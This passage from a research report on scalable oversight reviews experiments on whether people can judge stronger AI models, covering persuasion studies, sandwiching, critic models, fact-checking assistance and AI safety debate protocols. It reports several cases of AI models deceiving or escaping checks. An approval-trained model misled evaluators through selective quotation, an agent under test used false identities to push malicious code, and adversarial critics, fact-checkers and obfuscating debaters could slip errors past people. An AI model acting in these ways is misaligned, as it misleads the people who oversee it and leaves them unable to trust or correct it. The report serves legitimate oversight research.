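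The small reading model that Wen and colleagues trained misled people more often than this. Assuming half of its answers were right, the index for its evaluators fell to −0.17. The tasks were very different, since those evaluators had three minutes for a long passage while the quiz takers could draw on general knowledge. Even so, a weak model trained on approval was more misleading than a much stronger one that was just following instructions, so experiments with instructed models don't give an upper limit on how badly people can go wrong.

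Claude's influence declined over the ten questions, while human partners' influence didn't. Liu and colleagues suggest that people complied less once they had seen that the AI was unreliable. This protects people only if the model is wrong often enough for them to notice. Claude argued for the wrong answer about half the time. A model that was right on 99 questions out of 100 would give people little reason for suspicion and could still mislead them on the other one.

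### Plausible explanations for wrong answers

Evaluators often see an answer and an explanation without talking to the model. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, showed 205 people 40 exam-style questions, each with an AI's answer and a few sentences supporting it. Thirty of the answers were wrong. The researchers had filtered out the least trustworthy explanations. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7.

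In about 65% of cases, participants said they based their rating mainly on the explanation. In those cases, they rated wrong answers 4.53 and right answers 4.59, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Participants who relied on what they already knew were much better at telling the two apart, rating wrong answers 4.47 and right answers 5.76.

The near-equal scores overstate how gullible people were overall. Someone who recognises an error from what she already knows will say she relied on her own knowledge, which takes her out of the first group. Across all the ratings, wrong answers scored about 0.4 points lower than right ones. Participants also rated their trust without having to make any decisions, and none of them were professionals working in their own field.

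However, trust depended heavily on the difficulty of the question. On easy questions, trust averaged 3.69 for wrong answers and 4.98 for right ones. On hard questions, people trusted the wrong answers slightly more than the right ones. Explanations also earned the most trust when they read like an expert's writing, with a neutral tone and apparent evidence. As the capability gap grows, evaluators will find more of a model's work hard to check and will have less knowledge of their own to rely on. This is an extrapolation, because Fan and colleagues varied the difficulty of the questions rather than the strength of the model, but it seems reasonable.

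### Finding people's weaknesses by search

The language models in these experiments were only prompted, never trained on the people they were trying to influence. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) built an adversary that learned how to influence people, using simple tasks that needed no arguments.

The researchers first trained a neural network on choices people had made in a task, so that it could predict a person's next choice. They then used reinforcement learning to train the adversary against this network in place of people, rewarding the adversary when the network made the choices the researchers wanted. Finally, they tested the adversary on real people.

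In one task, people chose repeatedly between options that sometimes paid out, and the adversary controlled the payouts. A second tested whether people could hold back a response when they were supposed to, and the third was a social game. The adversary succeeded in all three. It needed no built-in theory of human psychology, because it could find predictable patterns in people's choices by trial and error on the stand-in.

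RLHF has a similar setup, in which the reward model stands in for people and the policy takes the adversary's place. Training can find the same weaknesses even though Dezfouli and colleagues were looking for them and a developer is trying to get good answers.

These tasks gave people only a few possible actions, so their behavior was easier to predict than their judgement of an essay or a program would be. But language offers far more ways to influence someone. Other researchers have applied the idea to AI advice. They modelled how people combine a recommendation with its explanation, then used the model to alter explanations to steer people toward decisions the researchers had chosen. Participants often didn't notice anything odd about the explanations.

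### A maintainer who refused

In at least one case outside these experiments, a person resisted an AI's pressure. In July 2026, an AI agent that UK AISI was testing tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, using false identities to press the project's maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer refused the code.

This was a real decision about a piece of work, and in that respect it is closer to evaluation than a conversation about policy is. False identities can make a change look popular, but they don't alter what the code does, and a maintainer can read the code. A maintainer can also reject a change without proving that it is malicious, while an evaluator who has to pick the better of two answers can't reject both.

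We can infer very little from one refusal about how often such attempts would work. An agent that persuaded half of all maintainers would still fail half the time, and an attacker spreading malicious code could approach many projects and need only one to accept.

### What carries over to evaluators

The 13-point shift on policy isn't an error rate, because someone who becomes more favorable to a policy after hearing 37 claims about it may have learned something, even if some of the claims were false. The experiment does show that people are bad at sensing when a fluent partner is making things up, and the similar trust scores for right and wrong answers are consistent with this. Evaluators therefore shouldn't rely on an impression of honesty.

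Most participants in the policy and manipulation experiments had no warning that their partner might mislead them, no training in how to notice it, and no pay for being accurate. Evaluators can be given all three, but it is uncertain how much this would help. The quiz takers had a mild warning and earned money for right answers, and they still went along with nearly half of Claude's wrong answers. Telling people clearly that the model will sometimes argue for a wrong answer might help more, but it could also lead them to reject more right answers.

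Knowledge seems to offer better protection. Fan and colleagues found that it helped a lot, although in the policy experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was only a little smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less). Developers can also decide what evaluators see. They can have evaluators rate an answer without first chatting with the model for 14 minutes, and they can limit the answer's length. A length limit would remove some of the advantage of volume, but not all of it, since the restricted AI still moved people about as far as the coached world-class debaters did.

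Other differences make evaluators easier to mislead than the participants in these experiments. A model trained on evaluators' approval can get better at winning it, whereas nobody trained the models in the policy experiments on the results of their thousands of conversations. Participants also had some chance of knowing the facts themselves, while evaluators of a much stronger model will often have to judge work they couldn't have done.

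It's hard to say which set of differences matters more. The persuasion experiments tested capable models on people who weren't trying to catch errors, while Wen and colleagues tested small models on careful evaluators. To find out, researchers would have to train a frontier model on the verdicts of trained, well-paid evaluators who know they may be misled, then measure those evaluators' false positive rate on questions they can't answer alone.

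## Can evaluators protect themselves by questioning the model and checking its claims?

Evaluators who can't judge an answer from their own knowledge can still question the model, look up its claims or have another AI model search for mistakes. To test whether any of these methods help, researchers need questions that the evaluators can't answer but someone else can, so that the evaluators' mistakes can be counted.

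### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from AI, proposed such a test in 2021 and called it sandwiching. The model is more capable than a group of non-experts but less capable than a group of experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model without consulting the experts, who only grade the results at the end. Cotra's example was whether people with no medical training could get a language model to give only sound medical advice without asking a doctor or reading the medical literature. If a method let them do that, people might be able to keep using it after models overtake the experts.

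Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran a simple version at Anthropic, described in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). They used multiple-choice tests with known answers in place of live experts. MMLU contains exam questions from high-school to professional level. QuALITY contains the reading questions that Wen and colleagues later used. Participants had five minutes for each QuALITY question, too little time to read a story of about 5,000 words. Participants could ask a chat model with 52 billion parameters anything they liked.

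| Who answers | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model scored about 10 points higher than the model alone. They developed tactics for questioning it. On MMLU, they asked for individual facts before asking the full question. They also asked about each option in a separate true-or-false question, clearing the conversation each time, to see whether the model's answers were consistent. On QuALITY, they asked for quotations and looked for them in the story.

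These averages come from only four people per task because Bowman and colleagues excluded the best of the five in each group, who outscored the model without any help. Participants also saw the right answer after every question, so they could learn which tactics worked. Real evaluators don't get that feedback. Participants were overconfident too. When their combined vote on an MMLU question had the maximum allowed confidence (99%), it was right only 81% of the time. They sometimes believed plausible false claims because they had no way to check them.

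### Checking the model or deferring to it?

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) examined the experiment's transcripts to find out why people and the model did better together. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they got the right answer and 5.6 when they got the wrong one, and they did best when they didn't ask the model anything. This is the opposite of what might be expected if cross-examination was catching the model's errors. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people often answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

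The message counts are weak evidence for this, because people ask more about questions they find hard. But a rough calculation shows that the strategy could produce the whole gain. If someone scores 57.2% on four-option questions by answering the ones she knows and guessing on the others, she knows about 43% of the answers. If she instead takes the model's answer on the other 57%, and the model is right on 57.2% of those, she scores 75.6%, close to the participants' 75.4%. The assumptions are too rough to justify so close a match, since people can't tell exactly which answers they know, but she could reach about that score without spotting any of the model's errors.

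Deferring to the model when unsure stops working as oversight once the model knows more than the evaluator. Suppose the model knows everything she knows and is right 95% of the time. If she defers whenever she is unsure, she also scores 95%, but she has approved every one of the model's mistakes.

The QuALITY result is harder to explain away. Participants had no time to read the stories, so they couldn't rely on knowing the answers, and Recchia and colleagues found no link between longer conversations and mistakes on this task. Checking quotations against the story worked because participants had the text in front of them and the model couldn't change it.

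### Questions people can't answer alone

Recchia and colleagues then ran a preliminary experiment on topics participants would know very little about. They asked 192 people two-option questions about medicine, contract law, evidence law and Lojban, a constructed language. Each person got four questions, and GPT-3.5 had answered exactly three of them correctly when asked directly, so anyone who always accepted those answers would have scored 75%.

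People who questioned the model freely scored 69%, significantly worse than the 75% the model scored alone. A second group first read AI-written arguments for both options and scored 73%, not significantly different from the model alone. Reading both arguments seemed to help on the questions the model got wrong, although the researchers hadn't planned that comparison.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the paper, examined how people avoided being misled by the model's errors. They did so in 72 of 192 cases (38%), less often than if they had guessed. In 20 of the 72, the model switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. In 40, people caught it contradicting itself, combined information from different replies, or both. Careful evaluators should do this, but a model that was good at deceiving people would keep its answers consistent,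 and a model that was mistaken rather than deceptive might not contradict itself either.

The main experiment gave people more time and outside sources. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers in the UK $17.50 a question to work through 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks. For each question, participants first estimated how likely each option was to be correct. They then read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which was right on 36 of the 48, and could revise their estimate. Next, they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI. Recchia and colleagues told participants that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Half of the participants also received six questions to look into, suggested by GPT-4.

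Participants scored 74% without the suggestions and 73% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither group beat the 75% they would have got by accepting every answer. The suggestions came from the same model that had made the mistakes, and subject experts thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Even among those GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was 55%.

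Ten other people answered the questions with web search and no AI. They averaged 73%, but their scores ranged from 50% to 90%, and the best two outscored all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. The scores of those 106 were much closer together. The comparison is tentative because the web-search group had only ten people and they weren't randomly assigned to it. It looks as if seeing the model's answers moved people's scores towards the model's score, which helped weaker researchers and held back stronger ones.

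### Why research made people surer of wrong answers

Participants' confidence in GPT-4's answer rose when they read it and rose again after they did their research. Research raised their confidence less when the answer was wrong, so it helped them somewhat to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. But on average, they were still more confident in the wrong answers after checking than before.

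Recchia and colleagues discuss two biases that may have influenced participants. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and pay too little attention to evidence against it. One participant couldn't work out a legal question and went with the model because "more often than not, AI is correct". Confirmation bias is the broader tendency to favor information that fits what one already believes. Another participant checked the model's answer, found nothing that specifically disputed it, and concluded that it must be right.

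Some increase in confidence would be reasonable. Suppose an evaluator is 75% sure of each answer before she starts, and her research exposes 30% of the wrong answers without ever casting doubt on a right one. When she finds no problem, she should become 81% sure. Her confidence in the wrong answers she exposes should drop to zero, so her average confidence across all the wrong answers should fall to 57%. In the experiment, this average rose, so participants gained more confidence from their research than it justified. However, the model made only 12 mistakes in the 48 questions, and misleading web pages about a few of them could account for part of the rise.

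Confidence in wrong answers still grew in the second of the experiment's two waves, even though the researchers had added a bonus of $15 per correct answer.

Recchia and colleagues say their results apply only to the simple methods and settings they tested, and are weak evidence about scalable oversight in general. Their evaluators were not experts, each question had only two options, and the help was either a pair of short arguments or a list of things to look up. Both models date from 2023. A current model would presumably write better research suggestions, but it would also make fewer mistakes. Evaluators would then have more reason to defer to it, and the remaining mistakes would probably be harder to find.

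### Getting another model to find the mistakes

A critic model does more of the evaluator's work than a list of research topics does. It points out possible flaws in an answer, so she only has to judge whether each objection is right. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (William Saunders and colleagues, 2022) tested this approach. Evaluators who saw a model's critiques found more flaws of every severity, especially minor ones, and took only slightly longer. They edited just 15.3% of the critiques they used, which could mean that the critiques were good or that people accepted them without much thought.

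*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained CriticGPT to review computer code. The researchers paid programmers to plant subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug. The programmers then ranked critiques of the altered code, knowing what a good critique should mention. Without this precaution, CriticGPT could have learned to raise objections that only sounded right, because it was learning from human approval.

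CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than OpenAI's contractors, who typically had five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on a review. On bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself, evaluators preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But CriticGPT also reported more nonexistent bugs and made more trivial complaints than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more false alarms. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance, but they didn't know which setting would produce the best training data. If false alarms lead evaluators to reject good answers, they offset some of the benefit of catching more bugs.

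Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft and deleted or added comments wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone. They also found about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, with fewer false alarms. So the contractors helped mostly by filtering the critic's claims. It is uncertain whether people could still do this when the claims are too difficult for them to check, since the contractors already lacked some of the knowledge they needed, such as knowledge of particular Python libraries.

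McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that an evaluator had rated "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases decided that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got a similarly poor rating. This suggests that evaluators had missed a lot, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the first covers only answers that CriticGPT had objected to. Some people may also have accepted wrong objections.

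Training with critiques could also go wrong in a less visible way. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may remove some human biases but introduce new ones. If thousands of evaluators use the same critic, they will tend to miss what it misses, which makes their errors more systematic.

### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

Google DeepMind studied how much of an AI assistant's work people should see. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk about the project, Bridgers (2024) explained that assistance can raise people's average accuracy while making them less accurate on cases where the assistant is wrong. Those cases matter most when a model is adversarial.

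Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to check single sentences from the replies of Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker that searched the web was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, while individual people were right 75.1% of the time. On the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote of several people was right 71.3% of the time. Letting people decide those sentences and the AI decide the others raised accuracy to 89.3%, which was better than either alone.

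They then showed people different parts of the fact-checker's output for these difficult sentences. People who saw its reasoning and verdict did better than unaided people when the verdict was right but worse when it was wrong, despite several warnings that it could mislead them. People who saw only the search results and selected quotations scored 79.3% when the AI's verdict was right, compared with 71.3% for unaided people. When it was wrong, they scored 64.0%, compared with 61.5%, a difference that could be chance. This was the only version that helped when the AI was right without hurting when it was wrong. Showing arguments for both verdicts neither helped nor hurt, perhaps because people ignored the long text. With the quotations, the combined accuracy of people and AI rose to 91.3%.

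Once the pool of evaluators had more practice, unaided accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the quotations no longer made a significant difference. Showing the AI's full output, including its confidence, now made people less accurate overall. Practice may also have contributed to the 91.3%, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again. Developers may gain as much from training evaluators as from building them an assistant.

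The fact-checker wasn't trying to fool anyone, and the method depends on that. People saw only the 15% of sentences where the AI was unsure. Based on the reported accuracies, the AI was confident in about 125 of the roughly 167 mistakes that remained at 91.3% accuracy, so no person looked at them. An adversarial fact-checker could get a false claim past people by being confident about it. It could also choose misleading quotations. Every quotation in the experiment was real, but the reading model that Wen and colleagues trained misled people partly by quoting selectively.

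### How a critic can mislead

A critic can cause errors without saying anything false, because people have limited attention and will focus on the issues it raises. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), a paper on scientific reviewing, reports suggestive evidence of this from its own small study. A detailed AI critique can cover a lot of evidence and also influence which issues the human supervisor considers. An evaluator who has worked through ten valid but minor objections may think she has examined an answer thoroughly, even if the critic left out the important one.

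Peer review is a useful place to look for such problems because the readers are specialists and the work is hard to judge. The AAAI conference on artificial intelligence tested AI reviews for its 2026 meeting. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), people who commented on the trial generally found the reviews thorough and actionable, but they also reported factual errors and misreadings of papers, and said the reviews could mislead human reviewers and decision-makers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of 82 papers from Nature-family journals. Their comments comparing AI reviewers with human ones included 260 about weaknesses and 132 about strengths. These comments are opinions, and people may be more inclined to write down complaints than praise, so the counts don't show how often an AI review led someone to a wrong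 decision.

Better tools can make checking easier. *ExCritique* (2026) describes an interactive display for examining many AI-written explanations alongside the automatic scores meant to measure their quality. In a controlled study with a short time limit, people found more faulty explanations with this display than with a simpler tool. The display helps people find patterns across many outputs that are easy to miss when reading answers one at a time.

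None of these critics was trying to deceive its users. A critic with the same aims as the model it reviews could leave out a serious mistake or raise false objections to a good answer, and either would be hard to tell from an ordinary error. Developers could use a critic from a different source or reward it for finding planted mistakes, as OpenAI did. But planted mistakes only test whether a critic can find errors of that kind, and an adversarial critic might report those and stay silent about others.

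### The right verdict for the wrong reason

Most of these experiments measure whether the evaluator's verdict was correct, so she gets the same score for rejecting a wrong answer whether the fault she found was real or not. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) argues that studies of scalable oversight have mostly overlooked this difference. An evaluator who finds real errors may be able to do so on harder questions, but one who relies on a rough signal, such as awkward writing, will fail when the model learns to write better. If she works with a critic, she may also reward it for false objections.

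Researchers built five collections of worked solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban. Each solution is either correct or flawed, and most of the flawed ones come with a record of where or what the error is. A judge first says whether the solution is flawed, then identifies the error. One set of programming tasks contains only arguments that reach the correct verdict on a program but misidentify its faults, so a judge who checked only the verdict would accept them all.

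The judges were eight AI models from 2024 and 2025, and their performance varied by model and subject. Another AI model decided whether each judge had described the right error. The same two-part test would work for people, with or without a critic, and would show whether assistance helps them understand a mistake or only leads them to reject the answer. Such tests are expensive to build because experts have to verify the material. In the medical collection, experts marked only 222 of 319 solutions as reliable enough to use.

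## How is debate between two models supposed to help a weaker judge?

A critic model helps an evaluator only if it reports the mistakes that matter, and it may not do so if it has the same aims as the model under review. Debate gives the two models opposing aims by rewarding the critic for exposing flaws in an answer and the other model for showing that an objection is false. A person decides which model wins.

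*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the original version of debate. Two models see a question, and each gives an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and then the judge picks the model that gave the most true, useful information. The developer trains a model by having it play this zero-sum game against copies of itself. Afterwards, the model can answer questions without a debate, because training has favored answers that survive one.

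"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a judge who asks where to go on vacation. One model says Alaska and the other says Bali. The judge prefers Bali until the first model points out that her passport won't arrive in time. The other replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may feel sure at any of these points and be wrong, so the debate continues until one model can say nothing more that would change her mind. A model that switches to Hawaii halfway loses, because it has conceded that its first answer was worse.

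The full case for an answer may branch into thousands of points and counterpoints, but a debate follows only one branch. Irving and colleagues argue that one branch is good evidence if both models choose their statements well. They compare this to the board game Go, where a novice can't evaluate a professional's moves but can count the final score and see which player is probably stronger.

"AI Safety via Debate" rests on the premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The argument for a false answer must contain at least one false statement, and the opponent has to expose only one. If the premise holds, the best strategy for both models is to tell the truth convincingly. Otherwise, training makes them better at lying, because they are rewarded only for winning.

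Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can settle whether the premise holds, and they ran a small one without human judges. Two programs debated which digit was in an image by revealing single pixels to a classifier. With six pixels revealed, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. This is an easy case for debate, because the revealed pixels are always accurate and rhetoric has no effect on a classifier.

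### Halving a million steps

Suppose an answer comes from a calculation with 2^20 (about a million) steps, and the judge has time to check only one. The model defending the answer, the proposer, states the final result and the state of the calculation halfway through. The opposing model, the challenger, says which half contains an error. The proposer then gives the calculation's state at the midpoint of that half, and the challenger picks again. Each round halves the disputed section, so after 20 rounds a single step remains for the judge to check.

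A challenger that knows the true states can always win against a wrong result. It picks the first half if the halfway state is wrong and the second half if it is right, so the chosen half always starts right and ends wrong. It repeats this each round until only a faulty step is left. If the proposer has told the truth throughout, every step is correct and the challenger loses whatever it picks. Ten more rounds would be enough for a billion steps.

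Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory they need, to show how far this can go. They replaced the judge with a fixed procedure H that returns 1 if it accepts the proposer's answer to a question q. If x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on are the statements in order, the proposer can force a win when

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

In words, there is an opening statement such that, for every reply, there is a further statement, and so on, with H accepting at the end. Without a challenger, only x₀ is left, and the judge can settle only questions whose answers come with a proof she has time to check. With a challenger and enough rounds, the game covers every problem in the class PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponentially many steps. "Polynomial" means growing no faster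 than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square. The judge's own work also stays polynomial. For example, she could settle how many primes are below some enormous number by adding and subtracting a few numbers and checking whether one number is prime.

The theorem assumes that both models play perfectly, which can take unlimited computing power. It also assumes that H suits the problem and never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real models to achieve all of it. The theorem is a reason to think that a judge's lack of time need not limit what she can supervise, but it doesn't show that a person's verdicts would be right.

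### Flaws that neither side can find

In the halving example, the challenger has to know which half contains the error. If it knows only that the final result is wrong and picks halves at random, its chance of reaching a single faulty step is 1 in 1,048,576. In nearly every such debate, the judge would see a correct step and rule for the wrong answer.

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that when people debated physics problems, dishonest debaters could often defend a false conclusion with a long argument that had only a few flaws, and neither debater knew where the flaws were. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but the honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct. The judge can't tell the two cases apart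 by checking a few steps, because those steps will almost always be right in both.

A slightly simplified version of their example uses RSA-2048, a number with 2,048 binary digits that is the product of two large primes. A fast test can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. The smaller factor must be below the square root of RSA-2048, and therefore below 2^1024. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime because there is no factor in the lower half of this range and none in the upper half. One of these statements must be false, but the honest debater can't say which. If it could keep choosing the correct half, it would find the factor after about 1,024 halvings, and nobody knows a practical way to do that.

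Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would defeat debate. The honest debater could explain that factors are very hard to find, so failing to find one proves little, whereas a flaw in the proof behind the fast test should be easier to find. The misleading physics arguments had no comparable feature for the honest debater to point out, and Barnes and Christiano could construct such arguments for every physics question they were studying.

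Honest arguments can also be long and fragile. One such argument already had around 30 claims when less than half of it was written out. If a conclusion depends on 30 independent claims and each is 99% likely to be true, the conclusion is only about 74% likely. To trust the conclusion, the judge would have to be more certain of each claim than people can reasonably be.

A capable model may well know an answer without being able to find the flaw in an argument against it. Experts who have learned from many cases can likewise be justifiably confident of things they couldn't prove to a layperson step by step. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if checking random parts of it would expose a flaw. This is possible if the argument is short enough to check thoroughly, or robust enough that only many flaws could overturn it. Later protocols rely on one of these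 two properties.

### Writing the whole argument out

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), the proposer must write down every step of its argument, so it can't hide a flaw in an unwritten part. The challenger reads all the steps and points to one mistake, and the judge checks only that step.

They prove that the number of human answers needed stays constant however long the argument is. The honest model's work grows only slightly faster than the argument's length, and it wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. This deals with obfuscation for arguments that a model can write out in full and people could check given enough time. For a large program, that would mean documenting why every part works. It doesn't cover knowledge that a model learned from experience and can't write out. The models must also predict accurately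 how people would answer each question, since people answer only the one in dispute.

The proof extends to people who don't always give the same answer. Suppose an AI model, the proposer, is reviewing research on caffeine and learning and leaves out a study because of a flaw in its method. It must state how likely a person is to agree that the study is flawed, say 75%. If the challenger objects, raters vote, and the proposer wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%. The proof also requires that small changes in opinion don't affect the final conclusion too much. If the probability of each human answer changes by at most δ, the probability of the conclusion must change by at most K × δ. The number of human answers needed grows with K².

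The published protocol uses a constant number of answers, but even with K = 1 it would collect roughly 20 million to settle one dispute. The constants were presumably chosen to keep the proof simple, and a practical version would need far fewer.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the judge has to read. It defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits, from the question and the transcript together, that she must read to be sure of the right verdict. Suppose the debate is about the output of a circuit of s simple logic gates. The proposer writes down the output of every gate, and the challenger gives the address of a gate whose output the proposer got wrong, which takes log₂ s bits. The judge reads the address and then three more bits, the gate's output and its two inputs. For 2^20 gates, she reads 23 bits, 20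 of which are the address.

In a debate, the amount the judge must read provably grows only with the logarithm of the question's length for every problem in PSPACE, and for a slightly larger class in which the judge also gets a fixed hint for each question length. If every bit of an n-bit question can affect the answer, she must read at least log₂ n bits, and choosing which bits to read at random barely reduces that number.

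This is hard to convert into hours of human work. Checking a logic gate requires no judgement about whether a summary is fair or advice is sensible. The proof also gives the models unlimited computing power, so obfuscated arguments don't arise. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the judge could still read so little if the models had limited computing power or the questions involved human values.

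### Estimating where the flaw might be

Halving is attractive mainly because most of the argument can stay unwritten, and writing everything out gives that up. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps that advantage by giving the challenger an easier task. A model called the prover breaks a claim into subclaims, and its opponent, the estimator, only has to estimate how likely each one is to be true. The prover picks a subclaim, labels its estimate too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down in turn. This repeats until a person judges the last subclaim. The prover's reward is the size of the estimator's error, counted as positive if the prover chose the right direction and negative if it didn't.

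Suppose a false claim rests on ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither model can identify it. The estimator can still rate each subclaim 90% likely to be true and the claim itself as false. In a one-round version of the game, if the prover picks a subclaim at random and challenges 90% as too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once, so on average it gains nothing. The full protocol also rewards the prover for exposing the estimator's inconsistencies between rounds, with larger rewards in later rounds.

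A dishonest estimator could give the same response to a true argument, and the honest prover would gain 0.1 whichever subclaim it picked. But if the argument had 1,000 subclaims, the estimator could assign each one a 0.1% chance of being false and lose only 0.001. The protocol therefore can't reward a true argument if a tiny chance of error in each part could overturn it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude such arguments with a condition they call stability. It requires that if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε, where ρ (rho) is a fixed number. Suppose a claim about a drug depends on what most studies found, and two thirds of them found that it works. The claim is overturned only if the answers for at least a quarter of those positive studies are wrong, so ρ = 4. A proof with 1,000 steps that must all be right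 has ρ = 1,000.

An honest prover wins if it can answer every subclaim and has at least one stable argument. An honest estimator wins on average across many questions, even when the prover's argument is unstable or obfuscated. Instability therefore makes the protocol reject some true answers without making it accept false ones. Such rejections would often happen in mathematics, where Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using machine-checked proofs.

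The theorem guarantees that some estimator can beat any given prover, but the right estimator depends on the prover, so training has to keep adapting one to the other. The estimator may also need much more computation than the prover. The proven upper limit on its computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. A revision in July 2026 corrected an error in the main theorem that came from the original definition of stability.

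### Rejecting fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The proposer splits a claim into subclaims and states an answer to each. If the challenger shows that the argument is too sensitive to errors, the proposer loses immediately. Otherwise, the challenger draws one subclaim at random, with odds calculated from the argument's structure, and the debate continues on that subclaim until a person judges the last one.

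Suppose a claim depends on whether most of 99 papers support it, and the proposer says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so the proposer is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. A challenger that picks one of the 66 at random has about a one in four chance of finding an error. If the proposer says that only 50 papers support the claim, one error could be enough to overturn it, and the challenger would have a 1 in 50 chance of finding it. The challenger can reject this argument as too sensitive to a single error.

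When an argument has d levels, each debate catches a false answer with a probability of at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that probability is at least 1 in 64, so 300 separate debates, each needing one human answer, would catch a false answer about 99% of the time. If every claim split into 99 subclaims, checking all the claims at the bottom level would take 970,299 human answers.

The challenger never needs to know which statements are false, so the proposer gains nothing by obfuscating. Honesty is also the best strategy for both models on every question, whatever the opponent does. This is a stronger guarantee than prover–estimator debate offers.

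The million-step calculation is a bad case for this protocol. Each claim depends on both halves being right, so ρ = 2. Over 20 levels, the guaranteed chance of catching an error falls to 1 in 1,048,576, the same as guessing.

Li and colleagues prove that no other protocol could do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box, which the models can question but not look inside. If every step of the calculation needed human judgement, reaching a verdict that was right at least 90% of the time would take about 839,000 consultations. This count includes the challenger's predictions of what people would say, so a person might still answer only once. But one of the participants has to go through most of the argument, as the challenger does in doubly-efficient debate.

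A second model may not always be necessary. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) studies protocols in which a single model convinces the judge of a result that depends on human answers. According to Li and colleagues, these protocols work if the result still holds when a small fraction of those answers are wrong, or if the answers follow a simple algebraic pattern. The first condition is a special case of low sensitivity, which suggests that an argument's robustness may matter more than having an opponent to attack it.

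### What the proofs assume about people

All the debate protocols end with a small question for the judge, and the proofs rely on the answer. The original theorem and the query complexity result assume a judge that never makes a mistake. The other three treat human judgement as a source of answers and define the right conclusion as whatever follows from those answers. If people consistently get some step wrong, the conclusion that follows from their mistake counts as right, and two models playing perfectly will reach it.

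The proofs allow for some human error. In doubly-efficient debate, K limits how much errors in human answers can change the probability of the conclusion. If K = 2 and the probability of each human answer is off by at most 5 percentage points, the probability of the conclusion shifts by at most 10 points. But this limit depends on the largest error on any question, so it guarantees nothing if people nearly always get one kind of question wrong.

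Stability gives similarly limited protection. Suppose people get each claim at the bottom of an argument wrong 1% of the time, and the argument has three levels with ρ = 4. The error can grow to 4% one level up, 16% at the next and 64% at the top. It reaches 64% only if the mistakes fall in the most damaging places, which is unlikely by chance, but an adversarial model would try to make that happen.

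Irving and colleagues also expect a reward model to judge most debates in place of people, which would add its errors to theirs.

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether debate can work when people answer some of the questions wrongly. In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues still listed systematic human error as a problem for future protocols. This gap is serious because each debate depends on one small question, and a dishonest debater has some influence over which question that is.

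## How accurate are people who judge AI debates?

The proofs about debate assume that the judge answers correctly, so only experiments can show how often real people pick the right side. In most of these experiments, the judge chooses between one right answer and one wrong one, so guessing would be right half the time. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge can question a single adviser, who argues for the wrong answer half the time.

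With two answers, the Youden index is twice the judge's accuracy minus 1, so it is 0.6 for a judge who is right 80% of the time and 0.2 for one who is right 60% of the time.

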